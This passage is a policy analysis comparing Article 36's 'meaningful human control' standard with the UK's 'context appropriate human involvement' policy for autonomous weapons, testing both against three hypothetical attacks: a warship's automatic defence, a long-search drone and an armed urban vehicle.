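The Bureau also reported that the ministry's AI ethics panel, on which Moyes sat, had not met since December 2025. So it did not meet after the February review began, or in the months when Carns made his remarks and the ministry settled its spending on autonomy.

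This does not breach either standard, since neither requires an ethics panel. The loss was also limited, because the panel could only advise and had taken no part in writing the policy on lethal autonomous weapons. But outside advice is more important under a flexible standard than under a fixed one. Officials need little help to apply a rule that a person must start each attack, but if the rule is that human involvement must suit the context, the result depends on who takes part in deciding what is suitable. A critic like Moyes could at least ask officials to explain their decision.

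In its June investment plan, the Ministry of Defence wrote that it was drawing on outside expertise through a "new AI Expert Advisory Group". The group appears in a passage about recruiting AI talent and has no stated role in judging weapons. The plan does not mention the ethics panel.

### The position under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026 and made Wes Streeting defence secretary, the third person to hold that post in a few months (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). The new government appears to have kept the 2022 policy. Its diplomats told the Geneva talks in September that it was critical to "maintain human judgment", and they supported the draft that separated "human" from "control".

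The government's clearest parliamentary statement on military AI that autumn did not mention human control or human involvement. In October, the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran was asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate the technology. She replied that it promoted "safe, legal and ethical development and use", and listed a UN resolution, a series of international conferences on responsible military AI, and work with NATO (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). The question was about cooperation, so the omission is weak evidence of any change, but it does show that a minister could now describe British policy on military AI without either of the disputed phrases.

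Burnham has meanwhile expanded the programme. On 24 August he signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data at Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, and on 22 September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, according to Cole and Wilkinson. The Ukrainian data could make British target recognition more reliable, but it could also produce target profiles that work well on Russian armour in Ukrainian fields and less well elsewhere. Article 36 wants a weapon's user to know about this kind of limitation.

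Burnham also inherited the June investment plan, in which the Ministry of Defence promised more than £5 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. One project will provide up to 24 "armed autonomous drones" to operate alongside Apache helicopters. In 2017 the ministry had said that Britain opposed the development of armed autonomous weapons. The two statements need not conflict. The plan does not say that the drones will choose their own targets, and an aircraft can fly itself while a person decides what it attacks. But the ministry now uses "autonomous" to describe equipment it expects to buy within four years, although it once used the word for machines it thought might never exist.

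The plan also promises a new strategic approach to defence AI and a "clear" policy framework on its responsible use. The ministry could use that framework to say whether software may ever strike by default and what a person must know before a drone loses contact.

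## Three attacks judged by both standards

Applying both standards to the same three hypothetical attacks shows where the difference in wording would change what British forces may do. In each attack, a machine fires without anyone approving the particular target. A warship's defences shoot down hypersonic missiles, a drone hunts for vehicles for six hours, and an armed vehicle in a city picks out people and shoots them.

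Article 36 set out three of its tests in 2013: information, a positive action and accountability. It later developed two more, which are limits on time and area and a target profile that the users understand. Under the British standard, officials weigh the weapon's purpose, surroundings, likely threats and risks. They also consider the human decisions across its lifecycle and check that its use is lawful. The ministry has endorsed the ship's defence, and Article 36 has called for a ban on weapons that target people. The other verdicts in the table are inferences from each side's published texts.

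| Attack | Article 36's standard | UK standard |
|---|---|---|
| Warship's automatic defence | Probably passes, if the crew switch it on for a particular threat and know what else is in range | Passes |
| Drone searching for vehicles | Fails, though a short search of a small, well-known area might pass | No clear answer in the published texts |
| Armed vehicle firing on people in a city | Fails, and Article 36 would ban it even with tighter limits | Almost certainly fails today, but no rule excludes it for good |

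### The warship

Suppose a frigate in open water receives warning of a missile attack. A sailor would react too slowly, so the captain switches the ship's defences to automatic for twenty minutes, and they fire at anything approaching with the speed and path of a missile.

The crew have most of the information Article 36 asks for. They know what triggers the system and can check for other ships and aircraft nearby. The system's range limits the area, the captain limits the time, and the captain is accountable for the result. Switching the system on less clearly counts as a positive action to start the attack. Shooting down one salvo within a few minutes is plausibly a single attack, and Article 36 accepts that an attack may involve several objects. But if the captain left the system on for a week, that decision would have little to do with the circumstances in which the system eventually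 fired.

Stop Killer Robots' *Elements of a Treaty* (2020) supports a pass on meaningful human control. The campaign, which Article 36 helps to steer, wanted its treaty to cover existing weapons that use sensors to select and engage targets. But it thought that Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". They work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human to override them.

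The chance to override is of little use against a hypersonic missile. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that several short-range defences, including the British-made Rapier, take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts argue that at such speeds a requirement for human approval becomes a brief chance to veto. To pass, the frigate's defence must therefore rely on what the crew know and decide beforehand.

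It easily meets the British standard, since the Ministry of Defence used this example itself in 2022. Lord Houghton went further at the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, suggesting that a system purely for a ship's self-defence in an obvious battle could have "almost full autonomy".

The standards differ a little if the frigate is near an airline route. In 1988 an American warship with the Aegis air defence system shot down Iran Air Flight 655, one of the failures that Bode and Watts studied. Article 36 would want the crew to know what else might match the target profile, including an airliner. Under the British standard, the busier airspace would count in favour of more human involvement and the speed of the threat would count against it. The policy does not specify which should carry more weight.

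### The drone

The drone resembles the one in the 2011 doctrine note that fires without its supervisor's approval. A commander sends it to spend six hours searching a hundred square kilometres of farmland for one type of armoured vehicle. It carries four missiles, recognises vehicles with software trained on images, and fires based on its own sensor data. The enemy is jamming its radio link, so nobody can supervise or recall it.

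The army has already tried some similar technology. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* also describes ASGARD, a British targeting project that featured in an exercise in Estonia. Its software identified and "fingerprinted" targets, and the exercise included the HX-2, a strike drone from the defence company Helsing. Targets went to another system for legal review, a collateral damage estimate and the choice of a weapon. Those steps apply to a target the force has already found. Staff using the six-hour drone would have to do the equivalent before launch, without knowing which vehicle the drone would find or who would be beside it.

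The drone does badly on Article 36's tests. The commander may know the farmland well at launch but much less about it by the afternoon, which is why Minor wanted only a short gap between judgement and strike. Four missiles fired hours apart, near different villages, would also be hard to call one attack, so the launch could not count as the positive action for all of them. The commander could accept responsibility for the whole mission, but it would be harder to blame them fairly for a strike they could not have foreseen.

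The target profile is another problem because the software may rely on features nobody has identified. Minor also asked whether a weapon that will attack some military objects and some civilian ones should stay out of places where the two are mixed. If this drone's profile also covers some combine harvesters, such a rule would keep it out of farmland, even if it usually hit the right vehicles.

The drone might meet Article 36's standard on a different mission, if it carried one missile and searched a small stretch of empty desert for twenty minutes, soon after a reconnaissance flight, using a heat and shape profile that its users understand. The standard therefore does not exclude every drone that chooses its own target, and a commander can use it to work out roughly what to change in a mission that fails.

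The British factors conflict, so a reasonable official could approve this mission or refuse it. Destroying armoured vehicles is a legitimate purpose. The Ministry of Defence contrasted the sea with a "complex urban environment", and farmland is somewhere between the two in complexity. Jamming is a reason for more autonomy, but the risk of misidentification is a reason for less. People, including the commander who set the drone's parameters, have made decisions throughout its lifecycle.

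The unpublished usage instructions that Goldie mentioned in 2022 may contain an answer, since they could limit the drone to one hour or allow it twelve. The ministry also promised a manual in 2024, *Dependable AI in Defence*, but said it would cover governance, accountabilities, processes and reporting, so it might not set a time limit for a particular drone. An officer who had read the instructions might therefore know whether the mission was acceptable, while Parliament would not.

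The law fills only part of this gap. General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a weapon without meaningful human control is not automatically unlawful. He thought human control was essential at present because machines might make mistakes, but he could imagine a machine reliable enough to comply with the law without it. On his view, the law would forbid the drone's mission if the drone was too likely to hit the wrong things. Article 36 would still object to a very accurate drone if nobody had made a timely judgement about each attack.

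### The armed vehicle in the city

The last case is an armed ground vehicle that a commander activates for an evening in a district where fighters are hiding among residents. It recognises people carrying rifles and shoots them without further human approval.

It fails Article 36's tests more clearly than the drone does. Someone with a rifle may be a police officer, a shopkeeper guarding the door or a fighter about to surrender. The users cannot know who will come round the corner, and each encounter needs its own legal judgement. Naming an accountable commander would not solve either problem.

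Tighter limits might help with control. The commander could activate the vehicle for five minutes outside a sealed building that holds only fighters, though one of them might still try to surrender. But Minor wanted to ban any weapon triggered by a person's presence, as well as weapons that people cannot control. She argued that weapons triggered this way treat human beings as objects, which she called "digital dehumanisation", and that biased systems would reproduce discrimination. Better control would not answer the first objection. Article 36 relies here on an additional rule, and a government could accept its standard of control without that rule.

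The British standard would almost certainly exclude the vehicle today, because the surroundings warrant less autonomy and the risk to civilians is severe. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Tsvetelina Van Benthem, then an international law researcher at Oxford, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that how doubt arises depends on the context. Somebody would have to turn that presumption into a setting for the machine. The ministry's ethical principles also require it to prevent unfair bias, including bias from skewed data.

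Officials could still approve the vehicle later under the British standard if trials showed that it killed fewer civilians than soldiers did. The ministry wrote in 2022 that there might be "a strong ethical case" for a system that produced a more ethical outcome. Article 36 would still reject the vehicle. Some people would consider the British approach better on this point, since a permanent ban could lead to deaths that a better machine would have prevented. This argument is serious, but it depends on trials that reproduce how frightened people behave in a city under fire, and such trials would be very hard to arrange.

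### Is "meaningful" any clearer than "appropriate"?

Applying Article 36's standard to these attacks required several judgement calls, such as how long a search may last and how many strikes make up one attack. A defender of the British policy could fairly reply that "meaningful" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate".

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that without a clear definition the phrase risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". At best, they argued, it would shift the debate to what "meaningful" meant. Van Benthem told the Lords in 2023 that one person could take meaningful human control to consist of programming the weapon and training its users, while another might require direct human input before every use of force.

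The best reply is that Article 36 attached minimum conditions to the phrase from the start. What counts as "adequate" information is open to interpretation, but it is usually clear whether a person took a positive action or whether a weapon has any time limit.

Another difference is that British officials weigh factors against each other, so a grave threat can make up for poor knowledge of the target area, whereas Article 36 requires every condition to be met. A drone whose users do not understand its target profile therefore fails Article 36's standard however grave the threat is. "Meaningful" is still imprecise, though, because a government could set absurdly loose limits.

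Horowitz and Scharre did not conclude that the phrase was useless. They proposed three components of their own:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful;
- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

This is close to Article 36's version, except that Horowitz and Scharre left open whether people must control each attack. They pointed out that a commander who sets the rules of engagement also exercises control, at a higher level. If that kind of control were enough, the six-hour drone would be much more likely to pass. Much of the strictness in Article 36's standard therefore comes from the words "individual attacks".

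They also asked what an extra standard would add if a weapon already obeyed the law. They considered malfunction, since an autonomous weapon that is lawful when it works properly could repeat the same mistake against many targets. This is a good reason to limit the number of strikes. A drone carrying one missile instead of four can make only one such mistake before anyone has a chance to notice.

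### Would the conditions rule out weapons already in service?

Horowitz and Scharre argued that states would be unlikely to adopt any definition that excluded weapons they already used without controversy. They counted at least 30 countries, including the UK, with defences that could fire automatically under human supervision.

Horowitz and Scharre thought the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had failed this test in 2014, when it demanded "full" awareness of the target area and a way to suspend every attack quickly. Commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and a stone can't be recalled after it leaves a sling. They preferred Article 36's requirement of "adequate" information. Article 36's three requirements from 2013 do not include a means of recall.

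Most ordinary weapons would therefore pass. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors, but has chosen that aircraft and knows how the missile behaves. Phalanx would pass if the crew switched it on for a limited period. The Harpy is a borderline case because it has limits on time and area and a simple target profile, but its users would need to know what was near any radar it might find. An anti-tank mine that stays live for years would fail because nothing limits its duration. The conditions would restrict some existing weapons, but not the ship defences that ministers usually cite.

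Bode and Watts have the opposite worry, that a definition drawn to fit existing air defences would accept too little control. They catalogued 28 such systems and studied several failures, including two in 2003, when American Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft. They concluded that automation had left operators with a role that was both minimal and "impossibly complex". In their view, control is meaningful only if operators understand the situation and how the system chooses targets, and can scrutinise its choices instead of trusting them too much.

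The frigate's defence would probably fail the last of these conditions, because nobody can scrutinise a choice of target when a hypersonic missile is seconds away. Bode and Watts selected the incidents because something had gone wrong, so their study cannot show how often operators lose control, but it does show that a supervisor's presence is weak evidence of control. On the frigate, judgement beforehand seems an acceptable substitute for scrutiny during the attack, since little is likely to change over open water in twenty minutes. It would be much less adequate for a Patriot battery that shares a busy sky with allied aircraft for weeks.

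### Making the standards measurable

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a 2024 paper by Boardman and McNeish of the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes how engineers might test for human control. The paper, which is not government policy, treats "meaningful" and "context appropriate" control as much the same idea. It uses six dimensions of control, each a matter of degree: whether people can choose freely between the available actions, can affect what the system does, have time to do so, understand the situation, understand the system, and can predict its behaviour.

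A NATO research group turned these dimensions into sample requirements for engineers. One requires a system to give a trained person sufficient time to understand the situation, make a decision and act on it. Another requires people to have the information to form a sufficiently accurate picture of the period when the system will act unsupervised. The group left each project to replace "sufficient" with a measurable threshold. Engineers would then check whether the system met it, probably by testing the system with users in live or simulated conditions.

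A project team might require commanders to predict 95 of every 100 targets the six-hour drone chose in trials, and forbid launches wherever civilian traffic could change substantially before the drone landed. Under thresholds like these, which are invented, the drone could fail the British standard as clearly as it fails Article 36's.

Boardman and McNeish accept that people sometimes have to exercise control in advance, but say this control is meaningful only if those people account for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that could arise. Few of these could arise in twenty minutes over open sea. In six hours over farmland, a crew might surrender or refugees might join a convoy. In a crowded city district, nobody could list all the contingencies.

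The researchers say significant work remains. Forces would need to reassess human control quickly when circumstances changed during an operation. They could also control each AI system individually but lose control when several worked together, which is a particular concern for something like the Digital Targeting Web.

Thresholds would make either standard testable, but someone would have to choose them, and a pass would mean little to outsiders who did not know how low the threshold was.
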